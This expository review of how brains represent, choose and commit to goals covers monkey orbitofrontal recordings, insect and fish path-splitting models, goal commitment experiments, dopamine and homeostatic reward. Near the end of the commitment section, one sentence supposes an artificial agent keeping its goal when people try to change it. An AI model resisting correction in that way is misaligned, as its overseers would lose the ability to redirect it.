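An animal runs to a well because it wants the water, so the brain also needs to represent outcomes. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded orbitofrontal neurons in monkeys choosing between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey was equally likely to choose one drop of juice A or three drops of juice B, one drop of A was worth three of B to it. Some neurons tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, some tracked the value of the juice the monkey chose, and others signalled which juice it chose.

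Value alone does not identify a goal. If a monkey values one drop of juice A as much as three drops of juice B, neurons that encode chosen value would respond the same way to either choice, even though the monkey wanted a different juice in each case. Neurons that encode which juice the monkey chose come closer to representing its goal.

The orbitofrontal cortex may also compute values, not just store them. *Hierarchical Brain Networks Active in Approach and Avoidance Goal Pursuit* reviews evidence that it does so when an animal has to combine information from different sources, and that damage to the region leaves simple conditioning intact. An extinction test after devaluation requires this kind of inference. *Foundations of human spatial problem solving* compared people's brain activity with a computer model in which value spreads from an active goal back to the states that lead to it.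 Orbitofrontal activity matched both the model's goal and the values that spread from it. In the model, eating until full turns off the goal of food, which immediately changes the values of all states.

*Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* found that orbitofrontal activity in rats was important for choices while the animals were evaluating their options. This activity mostly reflected the spatial features of the task, unlike the juice signals in monkeys. Prelimbic activity was not important, although prelimbic damage had made rats insensitive to devaluation in Killcross and Coutureau's experiments. Which areas an animal needs for acting on outcomes evidently depends on the task.

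Goals can also be rules about what to do. In 2001 the neuroscientists Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen proposed that the prefrontal cortex maintains patterns of activity that represent goals and the means to achieve them, and that these patterns bias activity in the rest of the brain. Their account explains how people do the Stroop task, in which they might see the word "green" in red ink and have to name the ink's colour. Reading is so well practised that the word supports the answer "green" with a strength of, say, 3, while the ink supports "red" with a strength of only 2. If prefrontal activity for the rule "name the colour" adds 2 to the colour pathway, the support for "red" rises to 4, which exceeds the 3 for "green". The prefrontal cortex only needs to contain a signal that determines which pathway produces the answer, not the answer itself.

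*Neural activity ramps in frontal cortex signal extended motivation during learning* notes that people with prefrontal damage struggle with the Stroop task and a card-sorting task in which the sorting rule changes without warning. This fits Miller and Cohen's account, though the usual limits of lesion evidence apply.

The brain has to maintain a rule despite distraction but change it when the goal changes. *Factorized Prefrontal Geometry of Goal and Uncertainty* (2025) examined this problem with simulations and brain scans of people making sequences of decisions while their goals and the task's uncertainty varied. Simulated model-free agents faced a trade-off between adapting quickly to a new goal and staying steady when outcomes were noisy. Model-based agents adapted well but varied in how steady they were, while people both adapted quickly and stayed steady.

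Brain scans suggested that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and the lateral (side) prefrontal cortex represented goals and uncertainty along partly independent dimensions. If the dimensions were completely independent, a decoder trained to read the goal in a predictable task would work equally well in an unpredictable one. The separability and robustness of people's goal representations was correlated with how flexible and stable their behaviour was, but this does not establish that the separation produces the behaviour.

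### A goal in several parts

These findings suggest that the brain may not keep a goal in one place. Randall O'Reilly and colleagues propose that an active goal combines a desired outcome, a plan for obtaining it and an expected cost. They assign the outcome to the orbitofrontal cortex, the plan to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the cost to the anterior cingulate cortex. For one of Basu's rats, the goal would combine water, a run to a particular well and the effort of running there. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014), which presents their broader framework, proposes that an animal generally needs an active goal and that this goal then dominates what the animal values.

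*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* proposes a different division of work, in which the amygdala and hippocampus supply motivational value, the nucleus accumbens (in the lower part of the striatum) helps to select a goal, and the prefrontal cortex predicts outcomes and triggers actions. *The anatomy of apathy* provides independent support for including cost. It reviews accounts in which the anterior cingulate cortex guides decisions about whether to continue with a plan or switch to an alternative.

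If a goal has several parts, decoding only one of them can mislead. A decoder applied to the orbitofrontal cortex might correctly identify water as the outcome but miss a rise in effort that is about to make the rat give up. An experimenter could test whether the parts form a single state by changing only the outcome signal. If activity for the plan and the effort then changed to match, the areas would be working as one system. If the rat kept its old plan, the parts would be separate signals that usually happen to match. Basu's rats recovered quickly, which is compatible with a distributed goal because other areas might have restored the disrupted signal, but the orbitofrontal cortex could also have restored it through its own connections.

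### Goals that shape the map

All these accounts allow the brain to represent its situation and its goal separately. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) suggests instead that the goal determines how the agent divides up situations. The paper draws on the Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who argued that people put different objects into one category, such as cups, because the objects serve the same purpose.

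In their theory, an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Each policy makes some experiences more likely than others, which gives a probability distribution over experiences. A goal is a ranking of these distributions. Writing $P \succeq Q$ to mean that the goal ranks $P$ at least as high as $Q$, two distributions are equivalent when

$$P \succeq Q \quad \text{and} \quad Q \succeq P$$

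A *telic state* is a class of distributions that are equivalent in this way. For someone who only wants to reach the park, all the routes that get there belong to one telic state. If the person also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass the café belong to a different telic state from those that don't, so the new goal changes how the agent represents the same streets. By contrast, when an agent with a successor representation changes its goal, it changes only its list of rewards $R$, and its predictions $M$ stay the same.

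There is good evidence that goals affect how the brain represents things. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reviews an experiment in which monkeys judged either the colour or the motion of the same dots, and their prefrontal responses depended on which judgement was required. In another experiment, people imagined using objects to anchor a boat or to start a fire. Activity in several areas of cortex reflected how useful each object was for the current purpose, not just what the object was.

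However, a separate goal signal could produce the same results. Under Miller and Cohen's theory, prefrontal activity for a goal changes how other areas respond, so observing such changes does not distinguish the two views. An intervention would be more informative. If the goal is a separate signal, changing that signal alone should redirect the animal at once without changing its map of the surroundings. If the goal is part of the map, redirecting the animal should require changing which situations the brain treats as alike.

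It might also help to test what animals remember about distinctions that did not matter to their earlier goal. Tolman and Honzik's rats learned the layout of a maze before there was any food in it, which suggests that they did not form their map in order to find food. But they may have had other goals, such as getting out. Amir and colleagues assume that the agent keeps a fixed model of its environment, so on their theory a person who starts to want coffee can still know where the café is.

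Experiments in the honeycomb maze provide some evidence for both views. When Ormond and O'Keefe moved the goal, the convergence sinks gathered around its new location, while the cells' place fields shifted only slightly. This looks like a stable map with a goal signal added, even though the same cells carried both. The place cells changed much more when the rats switched from seeking one goal to foraging for scattered food, although the different arrangement of the platforms could have contributed. A rat may therefore be able to keep the same map when its goal moves, but need a new one when it starts a different kind of task.

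## How do animals choose among goals and keep to the one they chose?

An animal approaching several equally attractive targets often aims between them at first, then drops them one at a time until one is left. People who have chosen a goal tend to keep it even when switching would bring a larger reward, and they attend more to it than to the alternatives. The evidence about choosing comes mostly from insects and fish moving through space, and the evidence about commitment mostly from people playing computer games.

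### A contest between directions

Sridhar, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The geometry of decision-making in individuals and collectives*, modelled the choice of a target as a competition between groups of neurons. When a fly approaches two identical posts, for example, each post's direction is represented by its own group. Neurons for similar directions excite each other and neurons for very different directions inhibit each other, much as activating some of a fly's FC2 cells reduces activity in the most distant ones. The fly moves in the average of the directions that the active neurons represent. As it gets closer, the angle between the posts widens, so the two groups excite each other less and eventually inhibit each other.

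The model represents this activity with $N$ simple units, each of which points to one target and is either on or off. How two units affect each other depends on the angle $\theta_{ij}$ between their targets, as the animal sees them:

$$J_{ij} = \cos\left(\pi\left(\frac{|\theta_{ij}|}{\pi}\right)^{\nu}\right)$$

A positive $J$ means excitation and a negative $J$ means inhibition. The number $\nu$ determines how soon one gives way to the other:

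| Angle between targets | $J$ if $\nu = 1$ | $J$ if $\nu = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 20° | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0 |
| 80° | 0.17 | −0.50 |
| 180° | −1 | −1 |

Together the units have an energy

$$H = -\frac{k}{N}\sum_{i \neq j} J_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j$$

where $k$ is the number of targets and $\sigma_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. Energy is low when units that excite each other are on together. The simulation considers changes to the units one at a time. It always accepts a change that lowers the energy, and it accepts one that raises the energy by $\Delta H$ with probability $e^{-\Delta H/T}$. Here $T$ is neural noise, so a higher $T$ means more random switching.

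The fly's course changes abruptly even though the angle between the posts changes smoothly. To see why, let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the fractions of all units that are on for each post, each at most 0.5. A unit for the second post gets support of $n_2 + Jn_1$, and units tend to switch off when their support is negative. Suppose $\nu$ is 0.5 and the second group's activity happens to dip from 0.5 to 0.35 while the first group's stays at 0.5. When the posts are 20 degrees apart, $J$ is 0.5, so the second group's support is 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6 and its activity recovers. At 107 degrees, $J$ is −0.75 and the support is 0.35 − 0.75 × 0.5 = −0.025. More of the second group's units then switch off, which reduces the inhibition of the first group, and the fly turns towards the first post.

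Noise causes the dip that breaks the tie between identical posts. But above a critical level of noise, the units switch so randomly that neither group can take over, and the path does not split.

With three targets, the simulated animal first heads for the average of all three. It then drops one of the outer targets, heads between the remaining two, and finally drops one of those. A model that only adds up noisy directions would pick the middle target, because the pulls to the left and right cancel out.

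The model also predicts that an animal becomes very sensitive to small differences between targets just before its path splits. This could help it notice that one target is slightly better, but the main experiments used identical targets and so did not test the prediction.

### Flies, locusts and fish

Sridhar and colleagues tested the predicted paths in virtual reality. Flies and locusts tend to approach tall dark objects, so the researchers showed them two or three identical black pillars in a white world. They tested 60 flies, 30 with two pillars and 30 with three, and analysed 122 of the 156 locusts they tested.

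With two pillars, most insects that chose one first headed between them and then turned towards one. Their paths split when the pillars were about 110 degrees apart for flies and 90 for locusts. The insects' eyes can resolve much smaller angles, about 8 degrees in flies and 2 in locusts, so poor eyesight doesn't explain why they waited. Before the split, their headings pointed towards the middle rather than alternating between the pillars. With three pillars, the paths split twice, as the model predicts.

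A little geometry shows how close the insects came before choosing. Suppose the pillars stand one unit either side of the midline, and an insect on the midline is a distance $d$ from the line joining them. If it sees the pillars at an angle $\theta$ apart, then

$$d = \frac{1}{\tan(\theta/2)}$$

From ten units away, the pillars are only 11 degrees apart. A locust chooses when $d$ is 1/tan 45° = 1.0, and a fly continues until $d$ is 1/tan 55° = 0.70. Waiting this long adds little distance. A fly that starts ten units away, follows the midline and then turns travels 10.5 units, compared with 10.05 for a straight line to the pillar.

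About 30% of the flies and locusts went straight to a pillar. The model can reproduce their paths with a lower $\nu$, which makes the pillars compete from further away. Sridhar and colleagues suggest that these insects may differ in the wiring of their visual systems or have an inborn preference for turning left or right. Both explanations are plausible, but researchers can pick a low $\nu$ for any animal after seeing its path, so the direct routes don't test the model.

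In the zebrafish experiments, a young fish followed moving virtual fish that swam side by side, and the researchers varied the distance between the virtual fish. The 198 real fish that followed two virtual fish swam between them when the two were close together and mostly behind one of them when they were further apart. Another 50 real fish followed three virtual fish, two of them 3 centimetres apart and the third 9 centimetres from its nearer neighbour. These 50 treated the close pair as a single target and spent about as much time behind the pair as behind the third.

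These experiments give good evidence that animals' paths branch, in three very different species. The evidence that a neural contest causes the branching is weaker, because the researchers did not record from neurons. They compared the insects' paths with scrambled versions of the same paths, which can show that the branching is real but not what causes it. Their simulations of animal groups also branched in much the same way when members gradually lost interest in a target the group was not approaching.

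### Endless indecision

Gorbonos, Gov and Couzin (2023), in *The Geometrical Structure of Bifurcations During Spatial Decision-Making*, analysed the model mathematically. In their equations, with noise of 0.2, the level in their main examples, the course between two targets becomes unstable at about 135 degrees if $\nu$ is 1 and at about 102 degrees if $\nu$ is 0.5. A value near 0.5 fits most of the flies, locusts and fish. The 102-degree angle is close to the one seen in the insects, but this adds little support for the model because $\nu$ was fitted to the same experiments.

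The analysis also explains why animals seem to make only two-way choices. At some points the equations allow up to four new directions. A simulated animal chooses only between the two closest to its current heading, because it moves on before its neural activity can settle into the others.

Some arrangements of targets can keep a very slow, noiseless animal from settling on one. With three targets and $\nu = 1$, its path may split infinitely many times as it shifts between the middle target and each of the outer ones. With four targets, it may move in loops and never reach two of them. Lowering $\nu$ makes the splits happen earlier and farther apart. In one arrangement of three targets, reducing $\nu$ to about 0.55 leaves only three splits, but in the arrangement from the insect experiments, the number of splits is still infinite at 0.5.

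Gorbonos and colleagues suggest that animals evolved a low $\nu$ to avoid these traps. Avoiding them would be a benefit, but simulations can't show that natural selection favoured a low $\nu$ for that reason. Noise also helps animals reach the middle target and break out of loops, so a real animal might rarely get stuck even without a low $\nu$.

### Do abstract goals work the same way?

In an online discussion of AI alignment, one participant suggested that people and animals might choose abstract goals in this way too. They would first move towards a situation that kept several goals within reach, then narrow the choice as they got closer. If circumstances changed, a decent alternative would still be nearby.

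With two pillars, an insect that keeps to the midline between them travels less on average than one heading straight for its chosen pillar only if the chance of losing that pillar is more than about 35%. Suppose the chosen pillar disappears when the insect is 0.70 units from the line joining the two. An insect that was heading straight for it has to cross to the other and travels 11.4 units in total. An insect on the midline travels 10.5 units whichever pillar disappears. If neither disappears, the direct route is 10.05 units.

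The insects headed for the middle even though the pillars were identical and never disappeared. The model also doesn't represent the risk of losing a target, so the simulated animals don't average directions in order to keep their options open, though that may be a useful side effect.

Abstract goals also often lack a useful midpoint. A cook torn between lasagne and curry gains nothing by making half of each, although a student torn between medicine and biology can study chemistry, which helps with both. In space, moving towards the middle brings an animal closer to both targets, and the widening angle between them triggers the choice. To extend the model to abstract goals, researchers would have to find an equivalent of the angle and show that it predicts when people drop an option. Until then, the suggestion is most plausible for goals that share their early steps.

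People may also settle on one target early, even in spatial tasks. Molinaro and Collins describe experiments in which people planned a route to one of two equally distant targets on a grid. A supposedly random disturbance then moved them closer to the other target. Switching would have been quicker, but people typically kept to their first choice.

### Choosing a goal for its value

Molinaro and Collins propose that choosing a goal is much like choosing an action. A person gives each possible goal a value and usually picks one with a high value, but sometimes explores others. The value may come from past success, from predicting what the goal would bring, or from watching other people. Someone might decide to become a doctor because their study of the body is going well, because doctors earn well, or because a parent is one.

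This account is partly circular, as Molinaro and Collins acknowledge. A person's goals affect which outcomes feel rewarding, and those rewards then affect which goals the person values. They think this loop may help explain how interests develop and why addictions persist. The loop can't explain where the first goals get their value, which must come from something outside it, such as the body's needs.

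The feeling of getting better at something can also make a goal attractive. Researchers usually measure learning progress as a change in performance. But someone trying combinations on a lock makes progress with each failure, because fewer combinations remain. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) call this latent learning progress and test whether it guides people's choice of goals in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*.

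In an online game, 175 people played alchemists. On each of 144 trials, a player chose one of six potions, added ingredients in some order and found out whether the recipe was right. Some recipes used two of the four ingredients, which gives 12 possible sequences, and others used all four, which gives 24. Players got no outside reward for making a potion.

The researchers measured how much of the search was left for each potion:

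$$L = 1 - \frac{\text{sequences tried}}{\text{possible sequences}}$$

$L$ drops to 0 once the player finds the recipe. In the model that best explained people's choices, the probability of choosing a potion $g$ depends on $L$ and on $S$, the player's recent success rate with that potion:

$$P(g) = \frac{e^{\beta_S S_g + \beta_L L_g}}{\sum_{g'} e^{\beta_S S_{g'} + \beta_L L_{g'}}}$$

The weights $\beta_S$ and $\beta_L$ were negative for most people. With values of −4 and −3, which are close to the averages, a player who has only three potions to choose from would have these preferences:

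| Potion | $S$ | $L$ | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet attempted | 0 | 1 | 9% |
| 18 of 24 sequences tried | 0 | 0.25 | 87% |
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 3% |

The player prefers the potion that is nearly solved, although every attempt at it has failed. Ordinary learning progress can't explain this preference, because performance hasn't changed. In a comparison of how well each model accounted for the participants, the model that explains this preference had an estimated share of 0.63. A version that also included which recipes were related had 0.22, and the model based on ordinary learning progress had 0.12.

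The participants were undergraduates who chose goals from a fixed list, in a game where each new failure ruled out exactly one answer. This made progress easier to count than it is for most goals in life. People also often invent their own goals, which the game did not allow.

A preference for nearly solved problems tends to keep people working on the same problem. Many players tried recipes for a single potion until they found the right recipe, and only then moved on. They also had some further tendency to repeat their last choice, judging by the improvement in the model's predictions when this tendency was added. The addition did not change which kind of progress best explained the choices.

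### Selection and pursuit

In *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, Randall O'Reilly and colleagues explain persistence by dividing mental life into two phases. While selecting a goal, a person carefully weighs the costs and benefits of the options. Once they have engaged a goal, they mainly value progress towards it. Each sign of progress produces a burst of dopamine, which strengthens the actions that led to it. This could be why someone can spend three hours playing solitaire even though they would never have decided to.

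Psychologists call theories of this kind Rubicon models, after the river Julius Caesar crossed when he passed the point of no return. These models also have to explain how people give up on a goal. O'Reilly and colleagues propose that a lack of progress is unpleasant and eventually prompts a person to reconsider. People change their plans more readily than their goals, so they first look for another way to reach the goal. O'Reilly and colleagues illustrate these ideas largely with everyday examples, so the ideas need testing in experiments that can measure how much persistence is too much.

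Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) designed such a test in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*. Thirty people played a game in which they filled nets with seafood and earned a reward only when a net was full. On each trial, they chose octopus, crab or fish and added the quantity on offer to the net. A net could hold only one kind, so switching to another meant throwing away the catch. The quantities on offer changed slowly, with occasional large jumps.

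Suppose a net holds 100 items and already contains 60 crabs. If the game offers 5 crabs per trial, filling the net will take eight more trials. If it then offers 25 octopuses per trial, starting over with octopuses will take only four, so the player should switch unless the offers are likely to change back. The 60 crabs justify persisting only because they reduce the remaining work. Holton and colleagues used a computer model to decide when people should have switched. The model sampled many possible sequences of future offers and chose the catch likely to fill the net soonest.

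People kept to their current catch longer than the model did, and this bias grew as the net filled. They had reason to switch when another catch had a better offer or when the offer for their current catch collapsed. The researchers call these reasons temptation and frustration. Both influenced people less as the net filled, but the influence of temptation fell more.

This difference helps to distinguish commitment from habit. In both, a person continues with something that is no longer the best option. A habit, as defined earlier, is insensitive to the current value of its outcome. The players, by contrast, kept responding to the value of the catch they were pursuing but increasingly ignored the value of everything else.

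Attention may help explain why the players persisted. In a separate task between decisions, pictures of the three kinds of seafood flashed on the screen and the players reported where each had appeared. They were faster and more accurate for the kind they were collecting, and their accuracy for it improved the longer they pursued it. They knew their answers would not affect the offers, so they had no reason to favour it. Players with a stronger attentional bias also tended to persist more (the correlation was 0.50), but this doesn't establish that attention sustains commitment.

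### The brain and commitment

Brain scans showed that, between decisions, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner side of the frontal lobes, tracked how full the net was. People whose activity tracked this more strongly persisted more and paid more attention to the current goal.

Holton and colleagues then gave the game to 26 patients with brain damage. Those with damage to the same region were less committed to their current catch and performed better as a result. Holton's doctoral thesis, *Mechanisms of Goal Commitment and Pursuit* (2024), reports that these patients gave up at appropriate times rather than just choosing more randomly, while patients with damage elsewhere tended to persist too long.

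The lesion results are stronger evidence than the scans that this region supports commitment, but like the lesion studies in rats, they meet only the weaker form of the causal test. Such damage isn't a general advantage, since Holton also found that patients with medial prefrontal damage did worse at a four-in-a-row game that requires longer planning, mainly because they overlooked relevant information.

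*Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement* (2026) reviews evidence that the ventromedial region also helps select goals by comparing their values. The review counts the rat's infralimbic cortex as part of this region, though it notes differences between species. Rats with infralimbic damage worked less for a devalued food even after long practice, which looks a little like the patients' readiness to quit. The resemblance may be superficial, because well-practised lever pressing and filling a net could depend on different processes.

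### When stubbornness helps

Merely choosing a goal can be enough to commit a person to it. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) describes an experiment in which adults and children chose between two goals before or after learning what each would cost. Those who chose first tended to keep their choice once they learned the costs, although they had not yet invested anything. Persistence is also often blamed on sunk costs, the time or money that a person has already spent and can't recover. Researchers have found sunk-cost biases in rodents as well as people.

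One review suggests that keeping to a chosen goal might be useful partly because reconsidering takes effort. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne can ignore other recipes and plan only the shopping for that dish. The plan can still change while the goal stays fixed. If the shop has no pasta sheets, they may drive to another shop rather than choose a different dinner. In one experiment, people tended to select goals with model-free strategies and pursue them with model-based ones. A stable goal also lets other people help, for instance by picking up the pasta on their way home.

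Commitment can also protect a decision from temptation. People often discount delayed rewards steeply at first and then more gradually, so that a reward of size $A$ after a delay of $D$ hours might have a present value of

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + D}$$

Suppose a home-made lasagne is worth 10 and a takeaway is worth 6 but is ready an hour sooner, and each value is divided by one plus the delay in hours. Four hours before the takeaway would be ready, the lasagne is worth 10/6 = 1.67 and the takeaway 6/5 = 1.2, so the person plans to cook. At the takeaway counter, the lasagne is worth 10/2 = 5 and the takeaway 6/1 = 6, so the preference reverses. A person who has stopped considering alternatives may walk past without making the comparison. There is some evidence that thinking about a goal suppresses related temptations, but researchers have not yet worked out in detail how.

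Finally, a concrete goal can motivate people when their underlying reason is too abstract to guide them. Someone may play football to stay healthy and see friends, but during the match they try to score, because wanting to be healthy gives little guidance about where to kick the ball. The goal of scoring can also keep an injured player on the pitch when continuing no longer serves either purpose.

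These benefits depend on being able to give up a failing goal. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly suggest that people compare progress on the current goal with a stored standard, such as their usual rate of success, and reconsider when progress falls too low. Animals seem to use a similar rule to decide when to leave a patch of food, comparing its yield with the average for their surroundings. Such a rule needs little attention to alternatives and would explain why players responded more to frustration than to temptation. But a person following it may never notice a much better goal while the current one is going tolerably well. In an artificial agent, persistence could also become a safety problem if the agent kept its goal when people tried to change it.

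How strongly an agent should commit to a goal therefore depends on its circumstances. Commitment helps more when comparing options takes a lot of effort or temptations are common, and less when good alternatives appear often and switching is easy. The fishing game was designed to reward switching often, so patients with less commitment did well. Researchers do not yet know whether people adjust their commitment to suit their surroundings, or how much of this kind of commitment they share with other animals.

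## Where do an animal's goals come from?

An animal's goals come partly from inborn needs and partly from experience of what meets them. A thirsty rat wants water without having to learn to, but it has to learn which well the water is in. People also pursue goals that meet no obvious need, such as finishing a crossword. A theory of where goals come from has to explain how an animal born with a few needs develops such varied goals.

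The designer of a reinforcement-learning program supplies its reward. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, point out that nothing in nature does this for an animal. The world provides the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and the animal's brain has to work out how good each one is. The best-known research on reward in the brain is about dopamine, and it mostly concerns how animals learn once the brain has made this judgement.

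### Dopamine as an error signal

Dopamine is a chemical that neurons in the midbrain release in the striatum, the prefrontal cortex and elsewhere. On the standard account, bursts and pauses in these neurons' firing signal a reward prediction error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

This is the correction from the model-free learning rule, written for states instead of actions. It equals the reward $r$, plus the value of the new state $s'$ discounted by $\gamma$ for one step of delay, minus the stored value of the previous state $s$.

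The classic evidence comes from Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, who recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys. At first the neurons fired a burst when a monkey unexpectedly received juice. After the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped at the moment it was due. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the equation predicts this pattern. Suppose the juice is worth 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the signal comes without warning, so that the value just before it is 0:

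| | Error at the signal | Error when juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning, juice arrives | 0 | 1 |
| After learning, juice arrives | 0.9 | 0 |
| After learning, no juice | 0.9 | −1 |

A prediction error trains behaviour, but it does not indicate what the animal's goal is. An error of 0.5 could occur when a monkey gets more juice or a bigger piece of banana than it expected. When a trained monkey gets exactly the juice it was working for, the error is zero. If the monkey has an internal state that represents juice as its goal, that state must be something other than the error, such as the activity of the orbitofrontal neurons that signal which juice a monkey has chosen.

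Newer findings complicate the standard account. *Reward Bases* cites evidence that dopamine neurons also carry information about movement and about what a stimulus looks or sounds like. It also reanalyses recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey, in which some neurons responded most to signals for banana and others to signals for juice. The paper acknowledges that one monkey is very little evidence. In insects, different dopamine neurons respond to sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant events. If mammals have a similar arrangement, dopamine could carry several errors at once, one for each type of reward. The neurons' combined activity would then show which type of reward had turned out better than expected, but not which one the animal was pursuing.

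Other researchers doubt that dopamine signals prediction errors. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that mice learn by looking backwards from a reward to find what usually comes before it, and that dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth finding. Their measurements of dopamine release in mice fitted this theory better than a standard prediction error model. Lechen Qian and colleagues replied in 2025 that an error model can explain such results if its states capture the structure of the task. Luke Coddington, Sarah Lindo and Joshua Dudman suggested in 2023 that dopamine sets how much an animal learns from an experience, rather than supplying the error. These theories differ on how dopamine trains an animal, but dopamine doesn't represent the animal's goal in any of them.

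### Hunger neurons

The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, monitors the body's needs and sends signals to the dopamine neurons, among others. Its AgRP neurons are more active when an animal is short of energy. In 2011 Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson used light to activate these neurons in well-fed mice, and the mice began to eat voraciously within minutes. *Reward Bases* cites a similar result for thirst, in which stimulating other neurons in the hypothalamus made animals drink within seconds even though they already had enough water.

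These experiments come close to meeting the strict causal test, since activating a particular group of neurons produces a particular kind of behaviour. But the neurons signal a need rather than a plan for meeting it, so a mouse with active AgRP neurons still has to know where the food is.

Hunger seems to make food more attractive as well as making its absence unpleasant. In 2015 Nicholas Betley and colleagues found that mice came to avoid flavours and places they had experienced while their hunger-promoting AgRP neurons were active, which suggests that animals eat partly to stop an unpleasant feeling. But in the same year, Yiming Chen and colleagues found that the neurons' activity drops within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, before it has eaten any. If the mouse wanted only relief from this activity, it would have little reason to take a bite. In a later experiment, Chen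 and colleagues activated the neurons only before food was available, and the mice still ate a lot afterwards.

### Reward as a reduction in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a formula that turns bodily needs into reward. They describe the body's state as a list of numbers $h_i$, one for each variable that the body regulates, such as glucose or temperature. Each variable has a setpoint $h_i^*$. Drive measures how far the body is from its setpoints:

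$$D(H) = \left(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\right)^{1/m}$$

The numbers $n$ and $m$ determine how steeply drive grows. If an outcome changes the body's state from $H$ to $H + K$, its reward is the resulting drop in drive:

$$r = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

With a single variable, $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, drive is the square of the deficit. The same two units of food then have very different values:

| Deficit before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
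|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

In the third row, the food takes the animal one unit past its setpoint, so the animal gains nothing by eating. In the fourth row, eating is a punishment. The formula also predicts that one need can reduce the value of satisfying another. If the animal with a food deficit of 6 also has a water deficit of 6, eating lowers its drive only from 50.9 to 39.4, so the food is worth 11.5 rather than 20.

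Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximises this kind of reward also keeps its body as stable as possible, provided that it discounts the future. A version with separate time steps shows why. If $D_t$ is the drive at step $t$ and drive stays within limits, then

$$\sum_{t \geq 0} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1 - \gamma)\sum_{t \geq 1} \gamma^{t-1} D_t$$

The left side is the total discounted reward. The animal can't change its starting drive $D_0$, so the only way to get more reward is to keep later drives low, especially in the near future. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final one, so a rat that ate at once and a rat that starved for a day before eating would get the same total.

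The theory can also explain why animals act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent learned the same response because warming up early kept it closer to its setpoint.

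Behaviour does not always follow drive, though. Juechems and Summerfield note that animals keep eating after an experimenter puts food directly into their stomachs, and that hungry animals consume saccharin, which has no nutritional value. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates an outcome's effect on the body from its taste and feel in the mouth. Saccharin would then be rewarding because it tastes like something nourishing. Juechems and Summerfield accept that animals also sometimes act purely for pleasure, as when someone who is full takes another bite of dessert.

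### The salt experiment

The homeostatic formula gives the value of an outcome the animal is experiencing, but it does not explain how an animal could want something it has only ever disliked. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational ‘‘Wanting’’*, showed that rats can want such a thing.

In one experiment, 12 rats each had a tube that delivered liquid into the mouth. When one metal lever slid out of the wall with a particular sound, the rat got a squirt of salt solution three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar solution, and a third lever predicted nothing. The rats learned to nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

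After at least 50 pairings of each lever with its solution, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt deficiency, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day, the levers appeared without any liquid. The rats approached, sniffed and nibbled the salt lever the first time it appeared that day, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their response to the other two levers did not change. Several days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the attraction partly reversed.

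In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active neurons. Fos rose most in rats that were salt-deficient and also saw the salt lever, both in the nucleus accumbens and in the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons. Neither the need for salt nor the memory of the lever seems to have been enough by itself to produce the full response.

This result differs from incentive learning, in which rats had to eat food in a new bodily state before they adjusted how hard they worked for it. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which rats that had to act to get salt also failed to anticipate its new value. They think a distinctive cue makes the difference. Their own rats approached the lever as a Pavlovian response, since nibbling it had never produced salt. The experiment shows that a need can instantly change what attracts an animal,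 but not that the rats had a plan for getting salt.

### Why stored values are not enough

Suppose training left the salt lever with a stored value of −1. The injection changes the rat's body but not this number, so a purely model-free rat would avoid the lever until it had tasted the salt and found it pleasant. Multiplying the stored value by three to reflect a stronger appetite would only lower it to −3, and the rat would avoid the lever more strongly.

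Robinson and Berridge explain the change with the model from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). Incentive salience is the power of a cue to attract an animal at a given moment. In this model, the brain adjusts the learned value $r$ by a factor $\kappa$ that depends on the animal's present state:

$$\tilde{r} = r + \log \kappa$$

When $\kappa$ is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the lever keeps its value of −1. If salt deficiency raises $\kappa$ to 20, the value becomes −1 + 3 = 2, and the lever is attractive. But the other two levers did not become more attractive, so $\kappa$ can't apply to every cue, and the brain has to know which lever goes with salt.

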